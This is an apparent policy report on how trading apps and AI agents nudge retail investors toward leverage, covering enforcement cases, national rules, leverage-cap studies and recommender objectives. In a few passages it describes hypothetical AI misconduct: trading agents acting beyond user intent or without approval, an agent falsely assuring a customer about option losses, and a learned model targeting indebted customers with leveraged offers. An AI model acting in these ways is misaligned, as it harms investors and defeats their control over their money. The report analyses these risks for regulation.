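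FINRA's case was more directly about leverage. In June 2021, it fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in compensation, plus interest. FINRA found that Robinhood had relied on automated programs, with little human oversight, to approve customers for options trading. The programs often accepted inconsistent or illogical answers, and Robinhood approved thousands of customers who didn't meet its own criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs. FINRA also found that Robinhood had given customers false or misleading information about whether they could trade on margin and how much they could lose on certain options trades. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

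American brokers have to check customers before letting them trade options, even if they never recommend an option. FINRA could therefore act without deciding whether Robinhood's app made recommendations. This requirement is probably the most useful American rule against nudges toward leverage, but it applies only to the initial approval. Once properly approved, a customer can buy a different option every day without the broker checking whether each one is sensible.

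The SEC also alleged, in a 2022 settlement that IOSCO summarises, that Charles Schwab had set the cash holdings of its "no fee" robo-adviser portfolios at a level that guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the holdings. The alleged conflict of interest pushed clients toward too much cash, not leverage, but the case shows that the SEC can already act when an algorithm's settings favour the firm, at least when the firm is an adviser and misdescribes its conduct. It is harder for the SEC to act against an execution-only broker that says nothing about how it ranks products.

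### Who is responsible for a trading agent?

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had approved any of these services and whether it required safeguards such as limits on funding, positions and order size. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses a third-party agent, and when the company behind an agent would have to register as a broker or adviser. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal.

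The letter includes a prediction that agents would move on from shares to options, crypto and futures. Even so, none of its questions mentions leverage, though many would help with it.

Robinhood says the customer makes the decisions. Its spokesperson told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, also argues in the article that people who give an agent permission to trade are as responsible as if they had traded themselves. This makes sense for a customer who writes detailed instructions and connects an outside agent. If someone tells an agent to buy $100 of an index fund every Friday, the broker doesn't seem to have recommended anything.

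The argument is weaker for the agents that Robinhood now offers in its app. In its July terms for employees testing the built-in agent, Robinhood called it "a first-party experience powered by a third-party large language model". Robinhood supplied the tools, the interface and the connection to the account, while the model came from another company. Robinhood also stated in the terms that the agent doesn't give advice or recommendations.

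Dana asked the agent to "make my money grow fast", and it proposed an options order. That proposal looks like a recommendation under NASD's factors, because it was specific, tailored and prompted her to act. It is less clear who made the recommendation. Robinhood could say that the model maker's software produced it, and the model maker could say that it only supplied a general-purpose tool.

Letting an AI agent trade without the customer's approval might make the platform's legal position worse. The agent might no longer be making recommendations in the ordinary sense, but choosing and placing trades with someone else's money is close to what a portfolio manager does, and investment advisers have a fiduciary duty that covers the whole relationship. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, leaves open whether such a system gives investment advice at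 all, and whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the software.

Fraud law has a similar problem, because many fraud claims require proof that someone intended to deceive or was reckless. If an AI agent falsely tells a customer that an option can't expire worthless, the statement is misleading, but perhaps nobody at the broker or the model maker knew the agent would make it.

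In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026, as a general principle, that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was giving his own views, not announcing a rule. The principle fits an agent that Robinhood builds into its app, but it is harder to apply to one that a customer brings from elsewhere, as *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* argues on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026). The post also reports that the SEC had published no reply to the House Democrats' letter by 13 August, though the SEC doesn't have to answer such a letter and may reply privately.

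FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. It also warned that badly tuned reward functions, the targets developers use to train an agent, could lead to decisions that hurt investors. An agent trained to maximise trades would be an example. FINRA recommends that brokers track what agents do and decide where they need human oversight.

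Good records could matter as much as a new rule in deciding whether a platform is liable. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer who spoke to Adoni, expects the first question in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. A court would need the customer's original request, the data and warnings the agent received, and the model version it used. She also expects more scrutiny of agents that favour products which earn the platform higher commission or more payment for order flow.

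### Britain's Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, applies to platforms even if they give no advice. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. IOSCO reports that the FCA's guidance lists exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand as an example of bad faith. The FCA also generally expects firms to assess how engagement features affect different groups of customers, and to test those features where appropriate.

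The FCA applied these ideas to leverage in a December 2025 discussion paper, DP25/3, warning that apps which steer savers toward CFDs or crypto could breach the duty. TradeInformer's *FCA warns that pushing investors to CFDs and crypto may breach rules* reports that the paper names push notifications, gamification, and default settings for investment amounts or leverage. It also says that firms may struggle to justify directing people toward high-risk products if they have little appetite for risk or little money to fall back on.

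An American broker could defend a high default leverage by arguing that a setting on a form isn't a recommendation. That argument wouldn't help a British broker much, because the FCA could ask why the broker chose 10:1 instead of 2:1, whether customers understood the setting, and what happened to those who left it unchanged.

The duty doesn't make firms responsible for every loss, since customers can still lose money on a risk they understood and accepted. To show that a nudge caused harm, the FCA would have to rule out self-selection. It is better placed to do this than outside researchers because it can ask a firm for its records and any test results.

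Vague rules also mean that a broker can't be certain in advance whether a leaderboard or an 8% price alert is acceptable, and two firms might reasonably reach different conclusions. The FCA found few worrying features in its 2025 review of trading apps, which might mean that the duty had already improved the apps or that the FCA was too easily satisfied. IOSCO reports that the FCA says it has taken action against firms that lacked good systems for spotting and responding to harmful customer behaviour.

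British customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Someone who lost £2,000 after a misleading alert might find a complaint worthwhile, whereas a lawsuit would probably cost more than the loss.

DP25/3 is a discussion paper and didn't create new rules. In July 2026, the FCA published the Mills Review, which considers how AI will reshape financial services by 2030. According to Adoni, the review discusses how AI agents could steer consumers' financial choices but doesn't directly address agents that trade.

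### The EU and its AI Act

EU law has a version of the American test. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation that a firm presents as suitable for a particular customer or bases on that customer's circumstances. A standard price alert usually doesn't qualify, but a suggestion to buy a specific CFD because of the customer's savings and goals probably does, and the broker would then have to check that the CFD was suitable for the customer.

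The EU's product governance rules also regulate how firms design and sell products. Each product needs a target market and a sales strategy that fits it, according to IOSCO. If a broker decides that its CFDs are only for experienced traders who can afford to lose their whole deposit, it shouldn't send CFD promotions to everyone who has bought an index fund. The rules apply even when a nudge isn't advice. Their weakness is that firms choose the target market themselves, and a broker has a reason to define it broadly.

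Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's guidance, financial losses can count as significant harm.

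The ban almost certainly doesn't cover a trading app's fixed-rule alerts, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It is more likely to cover a learned model. For example, a broker's model might learn that customers who are behind on their debts respond most strongly to leveraged offers late at night, and start sending them such offers. The ban could apply even if the broker didn't intend this, because it covers a system's effects as well as its objectives.

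Even so, a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or exploited a vulnerability, that it changed people's decisions, and that serious harm was likely. The Act doesn't treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulation, so a truthful personalised message about a volatile share would probably be allowed. The ban is therefore more likely to apply to an extreme case like the late-night offers than to everyday engagement features.

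The Act has no separate category for agents. Aristidou told Adoni that it also doesn't list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though she thinks this could change if agents damaged the wider market. In February 2026, ESMA published a briefing for national regulators on AI-based algorithmic trading, which Adoni describes as the clearest EU guidance so far for trading agents.

### Ontario, Australia and the international guidance

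Canadian law comes closest to the rule the SEC proposed and then withdrew. A firm must resolve material conflicts of interest in the client's best interest, and avoid any it can't resolve that way. IOSCO notes that this includes conflicts involving digital engagement practices. Execution-only platforms don't have to check each trade, but they must make sure the account is appropriate for the client.

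The Ontario Securities Commission (2025) reviewed how firms use these practices and published its findings in October. Some of the practices helped clients track savings goals, warned them about account security or encouraged them to invest for the long term. The commission was concerned about firms that used the practices to drive more trading, and about firms that lacked adequate policies. It told those firms privately what they had to change, so customers can't tell from the announcement whether their broker was among them or whether any of the concerns involved leveraged products.

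In Australia, companies that issue financial products must define a suitable target market, and they and their distributors must take reasonable steps to keep sales within it. The regulator, ASIC, sued eToro under these rules in August 2023. It alleged that eToro's target market for CFDs was far too broad. It also alleged that eToro's screening test was very hard to fail, because customers could change their answers as often as they liked and the test prompted them when an answer might lead them to fail. According to ASIC, nearly 20,000 eToro customers lost money on CFDs between October 2021 and June 2023.

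If ASIC's account is right, the screening test was itself a nudge toward leverage. Like FINRA's case against Robinhood, the lawsuit concerns who gets access to a risky product, not the wording of a particular message. Regulators may find cases about access easier to prove because they can examine a questionnaire and count the people who passed. In a case about alerts, they would have to work out what each customer would have done without the alerts.

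Australia also bans "hawking", which means offering financial products to retail customers during unsolicited contact. The ban covers phone calls, meetings and other real-time conversations, so it probably doesn't cover push notifications. It might cover a chatbot that starts a conversation by suggesting a CFD.

IOSCO surveyed 30 authorities in 26 jurisdictions for its May 2025 report, and most had no rules specifically about digital engagement practices. It responded with good practices that guide its members but don't bind brokers. The members disagreed about what to do next. Several wanted global guidance, Italy's regulator suggested considering specific rules, and the Dutch regulator preferred to encourage helpful features rather than ban specific features. Brazil's regulator warned that guidance would be hard to write while so little was known about the effects of these practices.

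Some countries already have rules that could apply well to AI. In Brazil, using an algorithm to give investment advice doesn't reduce the adviser's responsibility, and the regulator can inspect the source code. Thai firms must appoint someone who understands how their algorithms work. Inspectors could find the rule behind a price alert in its source code, but the code would reveal much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. They might learn more by giving the model the same customer request a thousand times and counting how often it proposes leverage.

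### One alert under different rules

Suppose a trading app's machine-learning model detects that a customer, Sam, often trades again soon after a loss. One evening Sam loses £200. Ten minutes later, the app sends the message "Tech shares are moving. Trade the index now", with a link to an order form already set to £500 of margin and leverage of 20:1, which Britain's leverage cap allows. Sam places the order, the index falls 2.5% overnight and the broker closes the £10,000 position, leaving Sam with £250 of the £500.

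American brokers can't offer CFDs to retail customers, so in the American version the app suggests an option that costs $500 and controls $10,000 of shares.

The broker could also have sent a neutral message, such as "The tech index is up 2% today", with the same link. The table gives a likely reading of each set of rules, though a regulator or court might disagree.

| Rules | Main question about Sam's trade | Would neutral wording protect the broker? |
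|---|---|---|
| US best-interest rule | Did the broker recommend the trade? | Possibly, especially if Sam had asked for such alerts |
| Withdrawn US proposal | Did the model put the broker's interests first? | Probably not |
| UK Consumer Duty | Could the broker have foreseen harm, or did it exploit a bias? | Only partly |
| EU product governance | Was Sam in the target market for CFDs? | Probably not |
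| EU AI Act | Did the system manipulate Sam, or exploit a vulnerability, with serious harm likely? | Probably |
| Canadian conflict rules | Did the broker resolve its conflict in Sam's interest? | Probably not |
| Australian distribution rules | Did the broker take reasonable steps to keep CFDs within the target market? | Probably not |

The original message looks like a recommendation under NASD's test, because the broker analysed Sam's behaviour and then urged a specific trade. If an American broker sent that message, it would have to explain why a risky option was in the best interest of someone who had just lost money. If it sent the neutral message, it could argue that Sam had made the decision alone, even if both messages led to the same trade equally often.

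In Britain, the timing would be a bigger problem than the wording. The broker knew about the £200 loss, and its model had learned that Sam tends to trade after losses. The broker would have a better defence if Sam were a wealthy, experienced trader who used the position to hedge, or if it had tested these messages and found that they left customers no worse off.

Uplift modelling could provide some of the strongest evidence against a broker. If its randomised comparison shows that alerts sent after a loss cause more 20:1 trades, and the broker keeps sending them, the broker can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the broker not to run the comparison. That advice is riskier to follow in Britain than in the United States because the FCA expects firms to test their features where appropriate.

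## Which limits and design changes reduce the harm?

Legal limits on leverage reduced retail traders' losses in the United States, and probably did so in Europe and Australia too. Much less evidence supports warnings, quizzes and redesigned apps. A leverage cap also protects people who were not nudged by an alert, which matters because many leveraged traders seem to have wanted leverage before they opened an account.

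### The British and European caps

In August 2018, ESMA limited the leverage that brokers could offer retail customers on CFDs, with lower limits for assets whose prices move more. Nearly all EU countries had made similar rules permanent by the time ESMA's temporary ones expired in July 2019. The limits below are from *The leverage substitution* (Pelster, 2022). The last two columns show what they mean for a customer who opens a £10,000 position with the minimum margin and no other money in the account.

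| Asset | Leverage cap | Margin | Move against the customer before close-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | £333 | About 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major stock indices | 20:1 | £500 | About 2.5% |
| Other commodities and stock indices | 10:1 | £1,000 | About 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | £2,000 | About 10% |
| Crypto | 2:1 | £5,000 | About 25% |

Britain's 2019 rules are nearly the same as ESMA's, but they allow 30:1 leverage on some government bonds, where ESMA allowed 5:1. They cover close-outs, negative balances and published loss rates, and they ban brokers from offering cash or other inducements to trade. In 2021, Britain also banned the sale of crypto derivatives to retail customers.

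Negative-balance protection matters most in a crash. According to ASIC, more than 15,000 retail CFD accounts in Australia fell below zero during five volatile weeks of 2020, before the country had this protection. The account holders owed brokers a total of A$10.9 million, or about A$700 per account, although brokers forgave some of the debts.

The FCA expected its rules to save retail customers between £267 million and £451 million a year. That figure is a forecast, so the case for leverage caps depends on studies of their effects after regulators introduced them.

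### The American currency cap

The clearest study is of American currency trading. In January 2010, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees this market, proposed capping leverage at 10:1. Most traders who commented objected, and the rule that took effect that October allowed 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. Some brokers had previously offered more than 100:1.

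*Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) used trading records from nearly 50 brokers to compare American traders subject to a leverage cap with similar Europeans, who had no cap at the time. The cap reduced Americans' monthly trading volume by 23%. Before it, the fifth of American traders who used the most leverage lost an average of 44% of their money each month. The cap improved their monthly returns by 18 percentage points, reducing their losses by about 40%. Traders who used little leverage saw no significant change.

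Even with that improvement, the traders who used the most leverage were losing about 26% a month. At that rate, $1,000 shrinks to about $400 in three months, compared with about $180 at the old rate. A 50:1 cap is loose by European standards, so these results don't show how much a 30:1 or 5:1 cap would reduce losses.

Heimer and Simsek found no increase in the spreads that traders paid, although brokers had warned that limits could make trading more expensive for everyone and economic theory gives some reason to expect this. The brokers' spare capital fell by about 25% relative to similar firms without retail currency customers, and only four of roughly 25 brokers stayed in the market over the following years. Heimer and Simsek suspect that the cap hastened the others' exit, but they didn't test this.

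### Why fewer choices can lead to better decisions

Heimer and Imas (2022), in *Biased by Choice*, argue that easy borrowing lets people put off admitting a mistake. Suppose a trader has all her margin in a losing bet on the euro and sees a promising trade in the yen. With enough leverage, she can open the second trade and keep the first. Under a leverage cap, she has to close the losing trade to free up the money. Standard economic theory, by contrast, holds that being able to borrow more never makes investors worse off, because they can always decline.

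An earlier draft, *Doing Less with More*, covers about 270,000 trades by 1,000 traders in the three months around the American rule. The cap reduced the disposition effect, traders' habit of holding on to losing trades, by about 13%. Traders closed losing trades sooner but were no quicker to close winning ones. The orders they had set in advance to close trades automatically didn't change, which fits the idea that people postpone a painful decision when they have to make it on the spot.

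The cap also raised the average return per trade by 0.019 percentage points before leverage. At 50:1, that equals about 1% of the margin on each trade, and these traders averaged about 90 trades a month.

Heimer and Imas found the same pattern in a laboratory, where participants traded six risky assets over 30 periods for small cash payments. Some could borrow an extra quarter of their starting money, and even this leverage of 1.25:1 made their decisions worse. They ended up about 80 cents poorer than those who couldn't borrow, and those who did borrow were slower to sell losing assets.

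The two studies of the American cap explain its benefits differently. Heimer and Simsek attribute most of the gain to lower trading costs and find that returns before costs barely changed, whereas Heimer and Imas emphasise better timing. If the gain came from timing, an app could try to reproduce it by asking customers to review their losing positions before opening a new one, but if it came from lower costs, that prompt would help only if people traded less.

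### What happened in Europe

Pelster used records from one CFD broker to compare 28,694 investors covered by the EU rules with 21,002 customers elsewhere. After the broker's leverage limit on shares fell from 10:1 to 5:1 for the covered investors, their average leverage dropped from 6.6 to 4.7, a fall of 1.87 relative to the others. In Arnold and colleagues' study, an alert raised leverage on shares by 0.1 to 0.2, so the cap's effect was at least nine times as large.

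After the change, EU customers could choose leverage of 2:1 or 5:1, or use none. An average of 4.7 implies that about nine in ten leveraged trades used the maximum, so the regulator's limit largely determined how much leverage people took.

Customers offset part of the reduction in leverage by choosing riskier assets. A position's volatility is the asset's volatility multiplied by the leverage, so someone limited to 5:1 can restore some of the lost volatility by switching from a food company's shares to a carmaker's. Pelster found that the shares people traded became about 7% more volatile. Combined with a 29% cut in leverage, that still reduces the risk of a typical share trade by about 24%, so switching to riskier shares undid roughly a sixth of the cap's effect.

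Investors earned higher and steadier returns after the cap, but those who had used the most leverage switched to riskier shares more than others and did not earn higher returns. In the American study, by contrast, the heaviest users of leverage gained most. The American traders started from far higher leverage and larger losses, which may explain the difference. Pelster included only people who traded with the broker both before and after the cap, so the results leave out anyone who quit or moved to another broker.

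### What happened in Australia

Australia introduced similar limits in March 2021, from 30:1 on major currencies down to 2:1 on crypto. Some brokers had offered 500:1. ASIC compared the next six months with the year before and found that:

- retail customers' combined net losses fell by 91%, from A$372 million to A$33 million a quarter
- the number of losing accounts fell by 51%
- forced close-outs fell by 87%
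- accounts falling below zero became 88% less common.

The number of active retail accounts fell by 29%, according to *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037* (Hobart, 2026). Losses per active account fell by nearly 90%, so customers leaving the market can't explain most of the improvement.

ASIC's comparison has no control group, and calmer markets may account for some of the fall. Wholesale clients provide a rough check because they faced the same markets without the limits, though they are generally richer and may trade differently. Money Management's *ASIC proposes CFD product intervention order extension* reports that the share of retail accounts losing money fell from 64% to 50% in the first three months, while the share of wholesale accounts losing money stayed near 63%.

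Caps seem to reduce the size of losses more than the share of customers who lose. In the year to June 2024, with the limits in force, 68% of Australian retail CFD customers lost money, according to TradeInformer's *ASIC review returns $26m to retail CFD investors*. This doesn't prove that the early benefits faded, because more people lose over a year than over a quarter. The A$458 million lost that year may also not be comparable with the A$33 million a quarter, because it seems to count only customers who lost, while the quarterly figure subtracts other customers' gains.

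The EU and Australia introduced leverage caps together with close-out rules, loss protection and limits on inducements, so neither case shows the effect of a cap alone. The American rule comes closer to showing it.

### Do traders find leverage elsewhere?

Brokers often argue that caps push customers toward foreign firms that offer more leverage and less protection, and there is some evidence for this. The chief executive of XTB, a Polish broker, said the firm lost more than 15% of its active customers just after the EU cap, according to Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped*. Pelster found customers on internet forums looking for brokers outside the EU. In a submission to ASIC, the broker Fairmarkets Trading said the number of CFD clients in Australia rose 121% between 2017 and 2019, and attributed this to Europeans escaping the cap.

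That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than half of the period it covers came before the EU cap, and Fairmarkets had a commercial interest in opposing limits. The customers XTB lost may also have stopped trading, which is one result the FCA hoped for.

Even if all of them had gone abroad, the cap could have reduced leverage overall. If 15 out of 100 customers kept using 6.6:1 with a foreign broker and the other 85 dropped to 4.7:1, the average would fall to about 5:1, a reduction of 24%. The result would be worse if the heaviest users of leverage were the ones who left and their new brokers offered them 500:1. Customers who left would also lose their legal protections.

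Regulators can make it harder for traders to avoid leverage caps by using brokers abroad. Traders could avoid the EU cap by using Australian brokers until Australia adopted its own cap. ASIC, the Australian regulator, reported in a January 2026 review that some brokers had begun blocking Australians from their foreign affiliates' websites.

Customers can also avoid a cap without changing country by becoming wholesale or professional clients. Australia's wholesale CFD clients lost A$738 million in the year to June 2024, more than its retail clients did. ASIC found that a few firms accounted for most of the switches from retail to wholesale, and it is now examining how brokers classify clients.

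Some Australian brokers calculated margin in a way that weakened the limits. If a customer held a £10,000 bet that an index would rise and another £10,000 bet that it would fall, the broker asked for margin on only one of them, or on neither. The customer paid charges on both positions, and closing one could suddenly increase the margin needed for the other. After ASIC intervened, 28 brokers refunded more than A$36 million.

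### Crypto, perpetual futures and leveraged funds

The EU cap raised crypto's share of customers' trades by about 1.8 percentage points at a broker where crypto made up roughly a tenth of all trades. In 2018 this may have reduced their risk, because almost nobody at this broker used leverage on crypto. At 10:1 leverage, a stock's typical daily move of 2% gains or loses a customer 20% of the money they put in, whereas a 5% move in unleveraged bitcoin gains or loses them only 5%.

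Robinhood's American customers can use perpetual futures to trade bitcoin at 10:1, five times the EU's cap on crypto CFDs. At that leverage, a 5% move in bitcoin's price would gain or lose them half their margin. A customer who turns to these contracts because of a cap on share CFDs could therefore take more risk than before.

Whether a cap applies to a perpetual future depends on how the law classifies it. In 2019, the FCA considered extending its limits to exchange-traded futures but decided against it, saying it would reconsider if it saw evidence of harm. In October 2026, ASIC proposed keeping its limits until 2037 and extending them to CFDs settled in digital assets. It also asked whether retail investors should be able to trade CFDs on options that can lose more than the premium. Hobart quotes an ASIC commissioner explaining that some products carry the same risks as CFDs but may fall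 outside the current rules because of how they are settled.

Narrow definitions have caused problems before. The FCA included turbo certificates in its 2019 limits because British CFD firms had said they intended to sell similar products if it left them out. Germany's regulator, BaFin, told the FCA that it did not have enough evidence of harm to limit them too, but later found that most German turbo investors lost money.

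Leverage is harder to cap in leveraged funds because it is built into the fund, not chosen by the customer when placing an order. A broker that offered a 5:1 CFD on a 2x fund would give the customer 10:1 exposure to the underlying index while complying with a 5:1 limit. Regulators could prevent this by basing each limit on the product's own volatility or by counting the fund's leverage toward the cap. Neither change would stop an app from putting a 2x fund at the top of a list, and the fund could still lose nearly all its value on a very bad day.

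### Warnings, quizzes and delays

Two episodes suggest that announcements alone do little. In January 2010, nine months before its leverage cap took effect, the CFTC explained that it wanted to limit leverage to protect traders. Heimer and Simsek treat this announcement as a rough test of a warning and find no significant change in leverage, trading volume or returns. In 2018, the broker Pelster studied told its customers several times that the EU cap was coming, but they didn't reduce their leverage until the day it took effect. Both messages were about a new rule, though. A warning on the order screen that shows how much a customer could lose might work better.

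Loss-rate warnings are harder to judge because Europe introduced them along with the caps. Australia planned to require them too but dropped the requirement. Finance Magnates' *What ASIC did not do* reports that the industry had mostly accepted the plan but doubted that the warnings would affect anyone's decisions. A customer who reads that 71% of accounts lose money may still expect theirs to be an exception.

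Sign-up questionnaires that check whether a customer understands CFDs could in theory keep out the people most at risk. ASIC tested the questionnaires of 48 brokers and found that most didn't do this. Some asked customers to declare that they belonged to the target market. Others made the right answer obvious, combined several questions into one, or had no answer that would lead the broker to reject an applicant. After ASIC intervened, 44 brokers improved their questionnaires, but ASIC hasn't yet reported whether fewer unsuitable customers now get through or whether losses have fallen.

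Customers also take the quiz only once, before they have a trading record. ASIC found that most brokers relied too heavily on it and did little or no monitoring of how customers fared afterwards. Monitoring could show, for example, that a customer had lost half their deposits in a month, which would be better evidence that CFDs didn't suit them than any multiple-choice answer.

Delays and extra steps could reduce impulsive trading. An Ontario Securities Commission review found that measures such as a confirmation step before a high-risk trade were promising, according to Investment Executive, though the article gives no effect sizes. In 2023, Britain introduced a 24-hour wait for people buying crypto from a firm for the first time. In the alert study, half the trades that followed a message came within 1.35 hours, so even a two-hour wait would outlast most of the initial reaction. But a wait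 that applies only to a customer's first purchase doesn't affect later ones, and a delay in closing a losing position could increase the loss. A delay therefore makes most sense before someone opens a leveraged position or increases its leverage.

Default leverage settings are easy to change, but the studies of alerts and caps didn't test them. A default of 1:1 would probably help customers who leave the setting alone. It might do little for customers like those in Pelster's study, most of whom seem to have chosen the highest leverage available. A broker could test this by randomly assigning new customers a default of 1:1 or 5:1 and comparing the two groups' leverage and losses.

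### Games that reward caution

The Ontario Securities Commission tested in 2026 whether game elements could encourage people to diversify, meaning to spread their money across several investments. More than 4,000 Canadians invested a hypothetical $10,000 in eight made-up companies' shares. Each of the four versions of the app with game elements used one technique:

- a live diversification score out of 100
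- a diversification goal with a display of progress toward it
- a leaderboard that ranked people by diversification
- bronze, silver and gold badges for reaching set levels.

All four techniques increased diversification by between 3.5% and 4.5%. Because different techniques had similar effects, drawing attention to diversification seems to matter more than the choice of game, as TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour* reports. The score was particularly effective for high-risk investors who started with their money in only a few shares, and they have the most to gain.

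The effect is modest, and people may respond differently with their own savings. Participants in the experiment also couldn't use leverage, which can easily outweigh the benefits of diversification. At 5:1 leverage, an index with volatility of 16% a year becomes a position with volatility of 80%, about twice that of the typical share in the alert study. A score that measured only diversification could therefore rate a very dangerous account highly. An app that offers CFDs could instead show what share of the customer's money a 3% market fall would wipe out, though that display would need its own trial.

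The Ontario regulator warns against rules so broad that they also ban helpful features. The results support this warning for leaderboards and badges, whose effect depends on what they reward, but not for points given for every trade, which increased trading in the regulator's earlier trial.

### Brakes that brokers build themselves

Some brokers already offer tools that slow customers down. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, shows warnings before certain risky orders, such as those for options that few people trade. It also has a "kill switch" that lets customers block their own access to a type of trading, such as derivatives, for at least 12 hours.

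The lock could help people who know they tend to chase losses, because they can switch it on while calm and can't undo it when they feel the urge to trade. But they have to recognise the problem first, and they can still open an account with another broker.

Zerodha could measure whether the lock works by offering it prominently to a random group of customers after a large loss, then comparing everyone in that group with customers who saw no offer. Counting the lock's users wouldn't show its effect, and comparing them with other customers could make it look either useless or better than it is, because they probably have worse trading problems but also more desire to stop. The warnings are easier to test, since the broker could withhold them at random and compare how many orders customers cancel and how much they lose with and without them.

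### Limiting products or limiting design

| Measure | Whom it can help | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage cap | Anyone trading the capped product, whether or not an app nudged them | Options, leveraged funds, foreign brokers and wholesale accounts | Hedgers, experienced traders and brokers |
| Entry quiz | Newcomers who don't understand the product | People who pass and then trade badly | Applicants, especially honest ones |
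| Delay or confirmation step | People about to trade on impulse | Determined traders, and agents that trade without approval | Everyone who trades, slightly |
| Limits on alerts and rewards | People who trade because of those features | People who joined to use leverage | Brokers, and customers who find alerts useful |

A leverage cap will prevent more harm than a ban on alerts if most leveraged traders would have sought out leverage anyway. Design limits become more valuable if apps turn many ordinary savers into CFD traders, because such limits could keep those savers from losing any money on CFDs. Regulators can cap leverage without knowing which is true, since a cap reduces losses in both cases. A cap also applies to orders placed by a trading agent, whereas a confirmation screen won't deter an agent.

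A cap still lets an app push everyone toward the maximum. Sam's alert, for example, offered 20:1 without breaking the British limit. In Arnold and colleagues' data, a message that caused a new trade added about $630 of exposure for every $100 of margin. A 5:1 cap would reduce that to $500, but without the message there would have been no new exposure.

Caps also require people who use leverage carefully to put up more money. Hedging £10,000 of a single company's shares with a CFD takes £1,000 of margin at 10:1 but £2,000 at 5:1, plus a reserve in case the price rises. A broker that held both the shares and the CFD could see that one offset the other, so regulators could allow more leverage for these hedges without raising the limit for everyone else.

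## What would a recommender that served the investor's welfare optimise?

A recommender that served the investor's welfare would rank suggestions by how well they fit the investor's goals after costs, stay within a loss limit the investor had set, and leave out leverage unless the investor asked for it. This is harder to build than a system that maximises trades. A broker's records include every tap and trade but not the investor's welfare, meaning how well an outcome serves the investor's own considered goals, including the risk they want to bear. The broker therefore has to train the system on a substitute measure, and any substitute can fail to track welfare.

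### What financial recommenders optimise now

Researchers who build learned recommenders for investments usually score them on profit and on customer preference. *FAR-Trans* (2024), a dataset for testing such systems, measures profit as the average monthly return on the top ten recommended assets over six months. It measures preference by how closely the recommendations match what customers went on to buy.

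In *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (2025), a language-model recommender predicted customers' purchases better than its rivals, but most of the rivals were better at picking profitable assets. The paper argues that customers ignore profitable suggestions they don't like, so its main measure counts profitable assets that customers bought. *Parallel and Multi-Stage Knowledge Graph Retrieval for Behaviorally Aligned Financial Asset Recommendations* (2025) uses the same measure and treats any gain over 180 days as profitable, so a fund that falls 1% gets the same score as a leveraged fund that loses nearly everything.

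In *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) try to improve both measures by recommending what the investors with the highest past returns bought. Their method beat the market average on each. But such investors often took large risks and were lucky, and copy-trading rankings have the same weakness.

None of these scores measures welfare. If a customer buys a 2x fund because of an alert, the purchase counts as a preference, so a system that learns to match purchases is in effect optimising for engagement.

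### Five substitutes for welfare

A recommender could optimise each customer's returns after costs, which a broker can calculate exactly. But in a rising market leveraged accounts tend to have the highest returns, so a system trained on those returns will promote leverage until prices fall. It will also count a successful hedge as a failure if the hedge itself lost money.

**Risk-adjusted wealth.** Economists subtract a penalty for volatility. The formula for long-run growth does this for one attitude to risk, and a more general version adds a number γ (gamma), which is higher for more cautious people:

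**value of leverage L ≈ L×m − γL²s²/2**

With the same round numbers as before, an average return of 5% above financing (m) and volatility of 20% (s), the best leverage is 1.25 divided by γ. A coin toss that could halve someone's total wealth gives a sense of what each γ means:

| γ | Smallest gain that would make the coin toss acceptable | Best leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 5:1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.5:1 |
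| 1 | 100% | 1.25:1 |
| 3 | No gain is large enough | 0.42:1 (less than half in shares) |

Whoever chooses γ therefore chooses the leverage. A broker could estimate γ with a questionnaire, but a few leading questions would produce a low number. Estimating it from past trades is worse, because a customer who left a default of 5:1 unchanged would look like someone who wanted 5:1. The broker also can't see wealth held elsewhere, so it can't tell a £1,000 hobby account from someone's entire savings.

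**Fit with stated goals.** The broker can ask what the money is for and when the customer needs it, then estimate the chance that a suggestion will meet that goal. This target is closer to welfare, but it is dangerous when the goal is out of reach. Suppose someone with £10,000 wants £20,000 within a year. Using the same numbers and ignoring interest, an unleveraged index fund has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doubling the money. Leverage of nearly 6:1 gives the best chance, about 18%, but the typical customer who used it would lose a third of the account. A system that maximised the chance of success would recommend that leverage. A better one would tell the customer that the goal was unrealistic, and would measure how far people fell short as well as how many did.

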